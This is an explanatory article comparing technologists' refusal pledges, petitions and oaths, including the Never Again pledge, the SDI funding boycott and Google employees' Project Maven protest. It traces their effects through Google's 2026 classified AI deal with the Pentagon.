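# Pledges by technologists to refuse work: the Never Again pledge, the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge and the Google protest over Project Maven

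## How does a pledge to refuse work differ from an oath to do good?

A refusal pledge is a public promise, made by many people in the same words, not to do a named kind of work. Physicists used the form during the Cold War, and software and artificial intelligence workers took it up in the 2010s. In 2016 employees of US technology companies signed the Never Again pledge, refusing to build databases for targeting people by religion or to help with mass deportations. In 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge. Its signers promised to have no part in weapons that select and attack people without human intervention. The same year, Google employees protested against their company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 that used machine learning to analyse drone footage.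 In a petition backed by resignations, they asked the company to refuse the work but made no promise about what they themselves would do.

Professions have long had a broader kind of promise, the oath of general beneficence. A person who takes one promises to use a skill for good and avoid harm, then decides alone what that requires. Petitions and company principles are often confused with pledges. A petition is a signed request that someone else act, and it commits the signers to nothing. Company principles are rules that a firm publishes for its own work and can change.

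A pledge to refuse work and an oath to do good can differ in what the text rules out, who judges whether someone has reached that limit, what the signer must then do, and who can check. The event that obliges a signer to act is the trigger, and how easily people can recognise it accounts for much of the difference between a strong promise and a weak one.

| | What it rules out | Who judges | What the signer must do | Who can check |
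|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal pledge | A named kind of work | The signer, against a public text | Refuse; some pledges add further steps, up to resignation | Colleagues and outsiders, if they can see the work |
| Oath of general beneficence | Harm, in general terms | The signer's conscience | Whatever conscience requires | Hardly anyone |
| Petition | Nothing, for the signers | Whoever receives it | Nothing | Anyone who can see the reply |
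| Company principles | Whatever the firm has written down | The firm | Follow the firm's ruling, as an employee | Outsiders can read the rules but seldom the contracts |

### Rotblat's oath

The best-known call for a general oath in science came from Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. According to Physics World's *The social conscience of scientists* (1999), Rotblat believed that scientists must accept responsibility for the human and environmental consequences of their research. He made the case at a world conference on science in Hungary in 1999 and again that November in the journal *Science*. By then, scientists and administrators from around the world had contacted him about it, according to Times Higher Education's *Rotblat pushes for an ethics oath* (1999).

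Rotblat wanted a Hippocratic oath for scientists and took its wording from an existing text. The biologist Lewis Wolpert traces that text to the Pugwash group in the United States, part of a movement of scientists against nuclear war. British Pugwash's *The Student / Young Pugwash Oath* credits the founders of the movement's student branch. The signer promises "to work for a better world", where people use science and technology responsibly, and not to use their education for "any purpose intended to harm human beings or the environment". The signer also promises to "consider the ethical implications" of their work before acting.

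That pledge includes a refusal, so it differs from a refusal pledge in degree. The ancient Hippocratic oath has more specific refusals. The physician swears not to give a deadly drug to anyone who asks, and not to cut for bladder stones. UC Davis' *Some Pledges for Scientists and Engineers* prints a text at the far end of the range next to the Pugwash wording. Its signers promise never to help design, make, test, maintain, aim or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the systems that deliver them.

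The word "intended" weakens the Pugwash refusal, because an engineer who believes that missiles keep the peace can sign it and go on designing missiles. The promise to consider the ethics of one's work is weaker still, since a signer can keep it by thinking hard about a job and then taking it.

### Perfect and imperfect duties

Philosophers describe this difference as one between perfect and imperfect duties. A perfect duty requires or forbids a specific act, as the duty not to make a promise one intends to break does. An imperfect duty requires a person to adopt a goal, such as the welfare of others, but leaves open how, when and how much to pursue it. Immanuel Kant gave the distinction its standard form in the late eighteenth century. On his account, a person who makes a lying promise on Tuesday cannot make up for it by being truthful on Wednesday, but a person who gives nothing to charity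 on Tuesday may not have failed in any duty. John Stuart Mill instead defined a perfect duty as one that gives some particular person a right to its performance.

Mill's version fits refusal pledges rather well. Neveragain.tech's *About the pledge organizers* describes signing the Never Again pledge as, among other things, asking one's peers to hold one accountable. Fellow signers therefore have some standing to complain if a person takes the refused work. If someone who promised to work for a better world takes a dull job in advertising, it is hard to see who could complain, or about what exactly.

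People who disagree about nearly everything else can also sign a narrow promise, and an outsider with the facts can often tell whether they have kept it. But it covers only what it names, so a client can sometimes escape it by changing the description of the work. Most signers may also give up nothing by signing, because nobody was ever going to offer them that work. A broad oath covers projects that nobody had thought of when it was written, but it rarely settles a case, because two sincere signers can reach opposite conclusions about the same contract and both keep their word.

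### One request under three promises

Suppose an engineer at a travel company receives a routine request to add a field for religion to a passenger database that the company runs for a government client. The request comes with no explanation.

An engineer who has taken the Pugwash oath must consider the ethics of a job before starting it, including whether its purpose is to harm anyone. If the job is to add a database field for religion, the client might say that the field is for arranging meals or airport chaplains. The engineer can write the code if they believe this, or decline if they don't. Either choice is compatible with the oath, so no colleague could show that the engineer had broken it.

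The Never Again pledge gives the engineer much more specific guidance. The Living Library's *neveragain.tech* reproduces the text, in which signers refuse to take part in creating databases of identifying information for the US government "to target individuals based on race, religion, or national origin". An engineer can check some of these terms against the facts of a project. A passenger record, for example, clearly identifies a person. If the client is a foreign government or a US state, the refusal arguably does not apply. Adding a field to an old database may not technically count as creating one, but a signer who relied on that distinction would have to justify it to the other signers. The purpose is the hardest to establish, because the engineer may have no way of finding it out.

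Even an engineer who doubts the purpose has to speak against the new field, whatever the client says about meals, because the pledge also commits signers to argue within their organisations for minimising the collection of data that would make religious targeting easier. An engineer who then discovers misuse commits to working with colleagues and leaders to correct it, then to responsible whistleblowing, and finally to resigning if the employer forces them to take part and they lack the authority to stop the work. These steps still depend on individual judgement, because they apply to misuse that the signers themselves "consider illegal or unethical". A companion website, *Accountability guides*, offered signers help with the checking through guides to building colleagues' shared knowledge of a firm's product design, legal policies and leadership.

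An engineer who has signed only the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* could build a religious register without breaking the pledge. Signers promise to "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. The preamble includes a warning about weapons "linked to surveillance and data systems", but the promise covers only the weapons. The pledge also sets out no steps for a signer whose employer asks for the forbidden work.

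### Does specific wording change behaviour?

The Never Again organisers thought that empty gestures keep people from real action, so they wrote a "specific, action-oriented pledge" and checked the signatures by hand. Research on honesty provides some experimental evidence on whether empty gestures have this effect.

For a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Janis Zickfeld of Aarhus University and colleagues recruited 21,506 people in the United States and Britain to play an online game. According to Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior—If the Wording Is Right*, players earned money in a sorting task, reported their own earnings and paid 35% tax on what they reported. They could lie without penalty but knew the tax would go to the Red Cross. A control group of 953 took no oath. Everyone else took one of 21 oaths, starting from a baseline promise to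 "provide honest information in this study".

The most effective oath tied the promise to the act, with players promising honest information "when reporting my final income from the sorting task". In the control group, 31.3% of players cheated and 22% of the tax went unpaid. With this oath, 18.5% cheated and 11.6% of the tax went unpaid. IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025), which describes the work of one of the school's own professors, puts the gain in honestly declared income at 8.5 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.9 points across all the oaths. The second most effective oath stated that misreporting was forbidden.

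Eleven of the 21 oaths made no difference. Young (2025) explains in *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?* that these mostly appealed to the player's moral character or alluded vaguely to social responsibility. One of them, "Honesty fosters trust in society", is close in spirit to the Pugwash wording, so the result counts in favour of the narrow form.

The point is modest because Zickfeld and colleagues tested honesty in a game, not refusal at work. Their players made a promise during a short online session and stood to lose a little money by keeping it, whereas a pledge signer may wait years before being asked to do the work they pledged to refuse, and then stand to lose a job. The players also promised in private. IESE Business School suggests that this may be why the moral appeals failed, and that such appeals might work better in public declarations, as all these pledges are.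 The wider research on oaths is also mixed. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a real but small effect, one study in which the oath made people less honest, and earlier work, especially outside the laboratory, that found no evidence of a benefit.

### The physicists who refused Star Wars money

The closest precedent for refusal at work is a boycott from the 1980s. In March 1983 President Reagan called for a shield against nuclear missiles, and the resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) or "Star Wars", soon offered research grants to universities. In 1985 David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, began a campaign against accepting the grants, as Physics Today reported that July. John Kogut and Michael Weissman started another at the University of Illinois, and the two campaigns merged.

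The joint text, which the American Physical Society has reproduced, called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous". Its signers made an unusually precise promise: "we pledge neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". Computer scientists at Berkeley made nearly the same promise in *Statement on Star Wars* (Thompson, Lawler and colleagues, 1985).

Unlike someone asked to add a religion field, a scientist who pledged to refuse SDI money did not have to work out what a client meant to do with the results, because the pledge depended only on the name of the funder on a grant. Its weakness was that it barred harmless research funded by SDI but allowed weapons research funded by the Air Force. Harrison Barrett, an optical physicist at the University of Arizona whose support came from the Air Force, told Science for the People, a magazine sympathetic to the boycott, that he could have drawn the line between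 the two funders but chose not to. He moved his effort to medical imaging.

Signatures came quickly. By the end of September 1985, 53 of the 73 physics faculty at Illinois had signed, according to Physics Today. The magazine's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed nationally by 13 May 1986, with majorities in 59 physics departments. In early 1988, Science for the People reported more than 7,000 signers in the United States and over 12,000 worldwide. The American signers included 57% of the faculty in the 20 highest-rated physics departments.

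Almost all of the pledge's signers were academics, who could turn down a grant and keep their posts. Pierre Hohenberg of Bell Laboratories pointed out that for staff at government and industrial laboratories, a pledge not to do the work amounted to an offer to resign. So these people, who were closest to the work, instead petitioned Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research, and about 2,100 signed. Most technology workers are in the same position as the laboratory staff.

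Kogut told The Christian Science Monitor for its 1986 article *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'* that the boycott aimed to slow the programme's growth and give Congress time to reassess it. The boycott seems to have achieved little as a way of withholding labour. The head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of the faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts. In June 1986 Physics Today observed that SDI and the Pentagon were funding a growing share of physics research even as more physicists signed. An SDI spokesman said in October 1987 that there had been "absolutely no impact". James Ionson, who ran the university grants, remarked that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one". The difficulty is replaceability, the degree to which someone else does the refused work.

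The boycott probably did more as a political signal. General James Abrahamson, the head of SDI, conceded in 1986 that the signature drive was "having a lot of impact", and Congress tried to cut $2 billion from Reagan's 1988 request. Congressional aides told Science for the People that the boycott had helped, but one of them could not say how much. Congress was also receiving critical reports, polls and the laboratory letter in the same period. The pledge was stricter than the profession's general view. In a random survey of 549 physicists, 62% opposed deploying SDI, but 77% favoured basic laboratory research on it.

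Some critics of SDI also disliked the boycott. Jack Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, shared the signers' worries about the programme but objected to colleagues pressing one another over whose money to accept. He argued that peer review should judge the quality of research, not the justice of a cause. His objection to peer pressure applies to any pledge that depends on peers to enforce it. Thirty years later, the Never Again organisers wanted signers to hold one another accountable but asked supporters not to pressure anyone into signing.

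## What did the Never Again pledge require, and was it kept?

The Never Again pledge was a response to Donald Trump's remarks about registering Muslims. In November 2015 a reporter asked Trump, then a presidential candidate, whether the country should have a database to track Muslims. Trump answered that there should be "a lot of systems", beyond databases, and that he "would certainly implement that". Days later he declined to rule out a database of all Muslims, but protested that a reporter had raised the idea and that he had not understood the question. Carroll (2015) reviewed the remarks in *Donald Trump's comments on a database of American Muslims* and concluded that Trump definitely wanted a database of Syrian refugees.

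After the election, Kris Kobach, an adviser on immigration, brought a plan for the Department of Homeland Security to a meeting with Trump. *Obama scraps post-9/11 registry that targeted Muslim immigrant men* (Caldwell, 2016) reported that the plan's top priority was to revive an old registration scheme for visitors from mostly Muslim countries. The Intercept asked nine technology companies whether they would sell any goods, services, information or consulting to help create a national Muslim registry. After two weeks, three had replied, according to its article *Of Nine Tech Companies, Only Twitter Says It Would Refuse to Help*: Twitter said no, Microsoft would not discuss hypotheticals and Booz Allen Hamilton declined to comment.

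In late November, a group of technology workers met at the San Francisco offices of Stripe, a payments company, for the first meeting of Tech Solidarity, a series that Maciej Cegłowski organised. One ground rule was that new technical tools cannot solve social problems on their own. Leigh Honeywell, a security manager at the messaging company Slack, left wondering how workers could influence their own employers, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties group she later joined. She led the drafting of the pledge, with Ka-Ping Yee and Valerie Aurora as co-organisers and advice from civil society groups. More than 50 people helped.

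They published the pledge on 13 December 2016, the day before the heads of the largest technology companies met Trump in New York. "We wanted to change the conversation around this meeting," Honeywell told the ACLU.

### What signers promised

In the version of the pledge that The Living Library reproduces, signers refuse to build a database of people "based on their Constitutionally-protected religious beliefs" and refuse "to facilitate mass deportations" of anyone the government considers undesirable.

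The pledge, whose name refers to the Holocaust, cites IBM's part in it, the wartime internment of Japanese Americans and the mass deportations that led to the murder of 1.5 million Armenians. IBM is the closest parallel to a modern software company, because its punch-card machines helped Nazi Germany count and sort people. The company has played down its role, and said in 2001 that most of the relevant documents had not survived the war. For the signers, this history is a reason to worry about ordinary records as well as sinister new projects, since a later government can use data collected for a harmless purpose.

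After the history, the pledge lists the actions signers commit to. The first is to refuse to help create databases that the US government would use to target people by race, religion or national origin. This is broader than the opening refusal, which mentions only religion. It would cover a scheme that registered Iranians or Syrians without asking their religion.

The list of actions does not mention deportation, so the refusal to facilitate it has no definition or procedure of its own. The text does not specify how many deportations count as "mass", or whether an engineer who maintains an immigration agency's email is facilitating them. A signer could reasonably treat deportation work as a misuse of data and follow the steps for misuse, but would have to infer that those steps apply.

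Next come duties about data that companies already hold. Signers promise to argue inside their organisations for:

- collecting and keeping less data that would make ethnic or religious targeting easier
- cutting unnecessary racial, ethnic and national-origin data from existing datasets
- responsibly destroying high-risk datasets and their backups
- better security, with end-to-end encryption as the default wherever possible
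- demanding proper legal process when the government asks for user data, even in small amounts.

These are duties to argue, so a signer who makes the case and loses has kept the promise.

Signers who find misuse have more demanding duties, which run from correcting it internally to whistleblowing to resigning. If they speak out, they must avoid endangering users. Those with the authority, such as executives, must use every available legal defence to stop the practice. The duty to resign applies only to people whom the organisation forces to take part, so an engineer whose manager moves them to another team can stay, but must still speak out if the misuse continues. Finally, signers commit to raising questions about the fair use of data outside their own company and industry.

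### How the signatures worked

To sign, a person added a file with their name and affiliation to the pledge's public code repository, and a volunteer merged it into the list. Anyone who signed by email had to send proof of identity, such as a LinkedIn profile. According to neveragain.tech, the organisers believed that a public pledge makes people more likely to follow through on a private decision. They also hoped that signers would find one another and organise. They warned that people could lose their jobs or face harassment or government persecution for signing.

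Published signature totals differ mainly because people counted at different times. About 60 people had signed at launch. Reuters counted more than 100 that afternoon (*Tech Employees Vow Not to Help Trump Surveil and Deport Immigrants*, Fortune, 2016). Etehad's *Tech workers pledge to never build a database of Muslims* gave a total of about 590 on 14 December. By the next day the total had passed 1,300, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tech company employees pledge to oppose Trump's proposed Muslim immigrant registry* (2016). The organisers reported over 2,500 names after a week. The list stood at 2,833 on 25 December, which fits both the "more than 2,800" that some reporters gave and the ACLU's "nearly 3,000".

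The organisers then stopped publishing new names. They explained in neveragain.tech's *Where to go from here* that checking thousands of signatures by hand was starting to burn out the volunteers. They reminded supporters that the pledge was "a personal, individual commitment", which people could still make without appearing on the list. No organisation was responsible for following up with the people on it.

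### Was the registry a straw man?

On the day the pledge launched, a Facebook spokesperson accidentally sent a reporter an email meant for a colleague. In it, the spokesperson dismissed questions about a Muslim registry as "attacking a straw man" and suggested saying nothing on the record, according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Spokesperson Calls Muslim Registry "Straw Man"*. Facebook then said in a statement that nobody had asked it to build such a registry and that "of course we would not do so". Baptist News Global reported that Trump's campaign denied he had ever advocated a registry.

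The objection has some merit, because a promise to refuse work that nobody will offer is easy to keep. But there was a precedent. In 2002 the Bush administration created the National Security Entry-Exit Registration System, or NSEERS, which Kobach wanted to revive. It required men and boys aged 16 and over from 25 countries to register and give fingerprints and photographs. All but one of the countries had Muslim majorities, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Registration Directive Further Criminalizes Undocumented Immigrants* (2025). More than 80,000 people registered. The Christian Science Monitor's *True menace or 'straw man'?* found no reported terrorism conviction from the scheme, and cited legal experts who thought a revived version would probably survive in court.

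NSEERS selected people by nationality and never asked their religion. If the pledge had not included the phrase "national origin", signers could have worked on a new NSEERS and kept their word.

The government had stopped using NSEERS in 2011, and it removed the underlying regulations on 23 December 2016, ten days after the pledge appeared. The Department of Homeland Security's *Removal of Regulations Relating to Special Registration Process for Certain Nonimmigrants* (2016) gives administrative reasons: the program duplicated data that newer systems collected automatically, and it no longer improved security. The next administration could still create a new registry, but it would have to publish a new regulation to do so, as the American Immigration Council's *Council Statement on the End of NSEERS* (2016) pointed out.

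A better reply to the straw-man objection is that a refusal announced in advance may prevent the request. Twenty-two advocacy groups urged companies to make such a refusal public. By 19 December Facebook, Apple, Microsoft and Google had said on the record that they would not help, according to an update to The Intercept's survey. The ACLU gives the pledge much of the credit for this. The pledge probably contributed, but the companies also faced The Intercept's questions and the advocacy groups' letter in the same fortnight, and they gave up little by refusing a hypothetical customer.

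Whether the refusals deterred anyone depends on what kind of registry officials might have wanted. The government hardly needed Silicon Valley's help to list foreign visitors by nationality, because by 2016 it was already fingerprinting and photographing nearly all of them on arrival. Companies such as Facebook held data on users' religion, so their refusal could have seriously hindered a list of Muslims that included US citizens. There is no evidence, though, that officials got far enough with such a list for a refusal to matter.

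No request from the Trump administration for a Muslim registry has become public. The only known allegation of such a request came from Alex Karp, the chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, who claimed on a podcast in September 2025 that a Democratic administration had once asked him to build a database of Muslims. He added that Palantir had never done anything like it. The Intercept (2025) reported the claim and disputed other things Karp said in the interview. Nobody appears to have corroborated his claim about the request.

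The second Trump administration did create a registry, but one based on immigration status. Since 11 April 2025, a rule has required noncitizens who had not previously registered to do so on a new form and, in most cases, to give fingerprints. According to Courthouse News' *Federal judge clears way for national registry for immigrants* (2025), a federal judge refused to block it the day before, ruling that the immigrant groups suing lacked standing. The government made the rule final on 29 June 2026, and its own immigration service runs the registration.

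The pledge's first commitment probably does not cover the registry of noncitizens, because immigration status is not race, religion or national origin. The refusal to facilitate mass deportations fits better. The Department of Homeland Security's *Alien Registration Form and Evidence of Registration* (2026) describes better information about noncitizens' locations as a benefit for law enforcement, and Human Rights Watch warned that the registry could help with mass deportations. Some of the pledge's signers worked in government departments, so the question may have been a practical one for some of them.

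### The deportation work that went ahead

Unlike the Muslim registry, deportation software already existed in 2016 and had a paying customer. Palantir had helped build FALCON and the Analytical Framework for Intelligence, systems that immigration agencies used. In January 2017 about 60 people protested outside Palantir's headquarters. Karp had just said of a Muslim registry, "If we were asked, we wouldn't do it," according to BuzzFeed News' *Palantir Tried To Placate Protesters With Free Philz Coffee*. The protesters wanted more, including safeguards against abuse of the existing systems. Karp's answer matched the pledge's first refusal but did not address the second, which concerned deportations.

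In April 2025, when the administration was openly pursuing mass deportation, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) hired Palantir for about $30 million to build ImmigrationOS. ICE wanted the software to help it choose whom to deport and track who had left the country, with information in close to real time. It is hard to think of a clearer example of the work that signers had refused to facilitate.

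In May 2025, 13 former Palantir employees published a letter condemning the company's work with the Trump administration. Allyn (2025) reported in *Former Palantir workers condemn company's work with Trump administration* that they hoped to set off a "domino effect" of resistance among technology workers. The letter was similar to the public objection that the pledge required. But the former employees had already left Palantir, so they were not withholding labour from ImmigrationOS, and the coverage does not connect them to the pledge.

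In August 2019, 60 Palantir employees took the gentler step of petitioning the company to end its ICE contracts, according to *Purge Palantir*, a campaign page from AFSC, a Quaker organisation. The following month, more than 1,200 students at 17 US universities pledged not to work with Palantir. This was a true refusal pledge, and it was simple to apply because it named the employer. Neither effort ended Palantir's work with ICE. In April 2026, Palantir's leaders published a manifesto urging technology companies to build AI weapons and not give in to protesters. Fortune (2026) interpreted this argument as aimed at employee resistance.

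### ICEout.tech

The largest recent protest by technology workers against ICE took a different form, an open letter at ICEout.tech. Workers were responding to the fatal shootings of two US citizens by federal immigration agents in Minneapolis in January 2026, Renée Good on the 7th and Alex Pretti on the 24th. The letter, which executives signed as well as staff, had more than 450 signatures by 27 January, according to TechRepublic's *Hundreds of Tech Workers to CEOs*, and more than 800 a day later, according to HR Grapevine's *Tech employees mount pressure on CEOs to intervene over ICE* (2026). By 6 February Bloomberg Government's *Google Employees Call on Company to End ICE, CBP Contracts* (2026) counted more than 1,700 on what appears to be the same letter.

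The letter is a petition, although Santa Cruz Works' *ICEout.tech* calls it a pledge. It asks chief executives to call the White House and demand that ICE leave US cities, to cancel their companies' contracts with ICE, and to speak out against the agency's violence. Signers don't promise to do anything themselves, so if a chief executive ignores the demands, a signer can go on maintaining software for ICE without breaking any promise.

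The organisers made this choice because technology leaders had reportedly persuaded Trump in October 2025 to call off a planned deployment of federal forces to San Francisco. The letter asked them to use the same influence again. A separate petition inside Google, which had more than 900 signatures by 6 February, demanded that the company cut ties with the Department of Homeland Security. Google declined to comment.

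### Did any signer refuse?

The 2016 list included people from Palantir, which later built ImmigrationOS. The Christian Science Monitor's *Trump stirs apolitical Silicon Valley* counted three signers who said they worked there, and Etehad also named the company among signers' employers. The organisers' checks make a hoax less likely, although an online profile does not prove employment. What the three did next is not public. They may have left before 2025 or worked on products unrelated to immigration. The pledge did not require them to leave Palantir merely because colleagues were doing the work.

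Coverage of the pledge and the later protests names no signer who resigned or turned down an assignment because of the pledge, and no one who broke it. This is weak evidence of whether signers kept the pledge, since an engineer who quietly declines a project, or never applies to a company with ICE contracts, leaves no public trace. The duties to argue for less data and better encryption are even harder to check, because those arguments take place in internal meetings.

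The promise about the registry went largely untested. The deportation work that signers had pledged to refuse did arrive, and the pledge did not prevent it, but whether individual signers kept their word is unknown. When the pledge was new, Linux Pro Magazine's *Taking a stand for ethical tech* said the real proof would be how many people carried it out. The organisers made this unusually easy to investigate by publishing signers' names and employers, but nobody appears to have followed up with them.

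## Did the Google protest over Project Maven work?

The Google protest is easier to assess than the Never Again pledge because the workers made two written demands of one company, which responded. Google left Project Maven and ruled out building AI for weapons. But Maven continued without Google, and the company dropped its rule on weapons in February 2025. In April 2026 it signed a much broader deal with the Pentagon, although hundreds of its staff objected.

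### What Google did for Maven

Bob Work, then deputy defense secretary, started Maven in April 2017 because the military was collecting more drone video than its analysts could handle. According to *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018), the first task was to build computer-vision software to help the analysts. Google signed an 18-month contract that September. Its technology helped classify objects and people in the footage and flagged images for a human to review. The company described the work as a test on unclassified images, "for non-offensive uses only".

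Google also stressed that it was supplying open-source software, which the Pentagon could have used anyway. Academics who backed the protest replied that Google was also providing engineering expertise. Their open letter, *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, came from ICRAC, a network of scholars who campaign against autonomous weapons. It cited reports that special operations forces had already tried the system in the Middle East on video from a small drone, and that the military planned to extend it to the larger Predator and Reaper drones. The academics feared that commanders would come to trust the software and drop human review.

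Staff had trouble finding out how large the contract was. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told them it was worth $9 million. Later reports said it was worth $15 million and could grow to $250 million, and Greene admitted that the first figure was wrong, according to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018).

### From the letter to the AI principles

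Most employees outside the cloud unit learned of the contract only in February 2018, five months after Google signed it. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that by 4 April more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter of protest. *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2018) reproduces the letter's two demands, that Google cancel Maven immediately and that it publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Besides making a moral case, the letter warned that Maven would damage Google's brand and make it harder to recruit.

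In their letter, the academics supported these demands and added a third, that Google pledge to have no part in autonomous weapons and to support a ban on them. In *Google's march to the business of war must be stopped*, Asaro counted more than 700 academic supporters in May, and by 25 June there were 1,179.

In mid-May, Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning over Maven and that the petition had nearly 4,000 signatures. Google was still defending the contract. On 1 June, Greene told cloud staff that the contract would end in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven", according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

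The protest very probably caused Google's decision not to renew the contract. Three people who attended the meeting said Greene told staff that the backlash had been bad for the company, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). Google had no obvious commercial reason to give up the contract, since Greene was trying to win more government business at the time.

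Google published its AI principles on 7 June. In *AI at Google: our principles*, Google listed four kinds of application that it would not pursue:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms"
- anything whose purpose conflicts with international law and human rights as widely understood.

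Google did less than the employees had asked. It let the Maven contract run out instead of cancelling it, and said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and recruitment. The new rules might not have excluded Maven, because a company lawyer could argue that the main purpose of software for labelling drone footage is not to injure people.

The principles do seem to have affected one large decision. In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers* reports that Google gave two reasons: it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and it lacked the required clearances. The lack of clearances might have been enough on its own. Microsoft employees urged their company to withdraw too, but it stayed in and won the contract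 the following year. The Pentagon later cancelled the contract.

### Signing, resigning and refusing a task

The letter was a petition, so its influence depended on how many people signed it. The 4,000 who did were only about 5% of Google's full-time staff. The dozen who resigned gave up far more than those who only signed, and one of them told Gizmodo that leaving was "the strongest possible statement" they could make. But a resignation takes labour from a project only if the person was working on it or was about to, and nothing in Gizmodo's account suggests that Maven lost engineers it needed.

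Early in 2018, a smaller group of engineers in Google's cloud division did what a refusal pledge would ask of its signers and refused to build a security feature called an air gap. Colleagues called them the "Group of Nine". An air gap keeps one customer's data and computing on dedicated hardware, physically separate from other machines on a network. Google needed the feature to compete for sensitive military contracts. Amazon and Microsoft already had the certification those contracts required.

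Bloomberg based its account on four current and former employees, who did not name the engineers. One source said Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, postponed the feature in response. Another said the group got the feature's scope reduced. In either case, the small group of engineers won a concession before the mass petition had won anything, and the sources thought the engineers' boycott helped set off the larger protest.

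However, Bloomberg noted that the feature was not technically very difficult and that Google could easily find others to build it. Google later developed an air-gapped cloud, which it sells to governments. Like the physicists who refused Star Wars funding, the nine engineers probably achieved more by setting an example than by withholding their labour.

### The deal of April 2026

Project Maven continued after Google's involvement ended. Palantir's version is now a core military system with multi-year funding, according to The Next Web. Google returned to military work, winning a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and supplying its Gemini models to the department's staff. In February 2025 it removed the exclusions on weapons and surveillance from its principles, less than seven years after adopting them, arguing that democracies should lead in developing AI.

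By then the Pentagon was becoming a major customer for AI. In 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with several AI companies, then pressed them to accept "all lawful use" terms, which let a government use an AI system for any legal purpose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to give up its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The government responded by designating it a supply-chain risk in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Google was negotiating after this designation, and after OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the terms.

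On 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to turn down classified military work. AFP's *Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that the signers included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes them as writing that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes". They also argued that Google cannot monitor what a customer does with its models on an isolated classified network, so trust is the only safeguard.

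Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. the same day, according to a person familiar with it cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) summarises the main terms, which the technology news site The Information obtained. The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper human control. But Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

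Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that experts considered the restrictions unenforceable. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, judged the terms more permissive than OpenAI's, although only part of OpenAI's contract was public. The word "lawful" could also allow what amounts in practice to mass surveillance, because US agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI.

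Google argued that giving the Pentagon access to its commercial models on standard terms was a responsible way to support national security. It said it still opposed using AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, told staff that Google had "proudly" worked with defence departments, according to the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*. A spokesperson described Google as part of "a broad consortium" of companies doing such work, in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Google had less reason to fear standing out than in 2018. On 1 May the Pentagon named it among eight companies with agreements covering AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind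 Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

### Did 2018 have a lasting effect?

The best evidence that the protest worked is a New York Times report of 18 March 2026. Two people familiar with the negotiations said some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract after the 2018 protests. Several Google researchers, including the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had just signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. A former official said the signing had added to the concern, and that some in the administration feared Google would back out again.

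These accounts of what some officials thought are anonymous but plausible. If they are right, the protest still made Google look like a risky supplier eight years later. Google still signed a deal less than six weeks after that. The distrust may even have hurt the protesters' cause, because a company known for backing out has a reason to accept a contract that gives it no veto. No public evidence shows whether this influenced Google's terms.

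The protest's main achievement was probably to keep Google wary of military AI for several years. This was much less than the permanent ban on warfare technology that the letter demanded.

### Three objections to refusing

Maven illustrates how replaceable a supplier can be. More than 100 companies attended an industry event about the project in October 2017, so the Pentagon had many alternatives to Google. It has since begun replacing Anthropic, an even more prominent supplier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes a fast-tracked migration to other companies' models.

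If another company takes over the work, the case for refusal depends on what the refusers wanted. The 2018 letter asked Google to stay out of the business of war, and Google could do that even if Palantir took over the work. Signers who hoped for fewer drone strikes have a weaker case. They can reply that changing suppliers takes the military time and money, and that one company's refusal may encourage others. The second argument looks weak after 2026, when rivals rushed to accept the terms Anthropic had refused.

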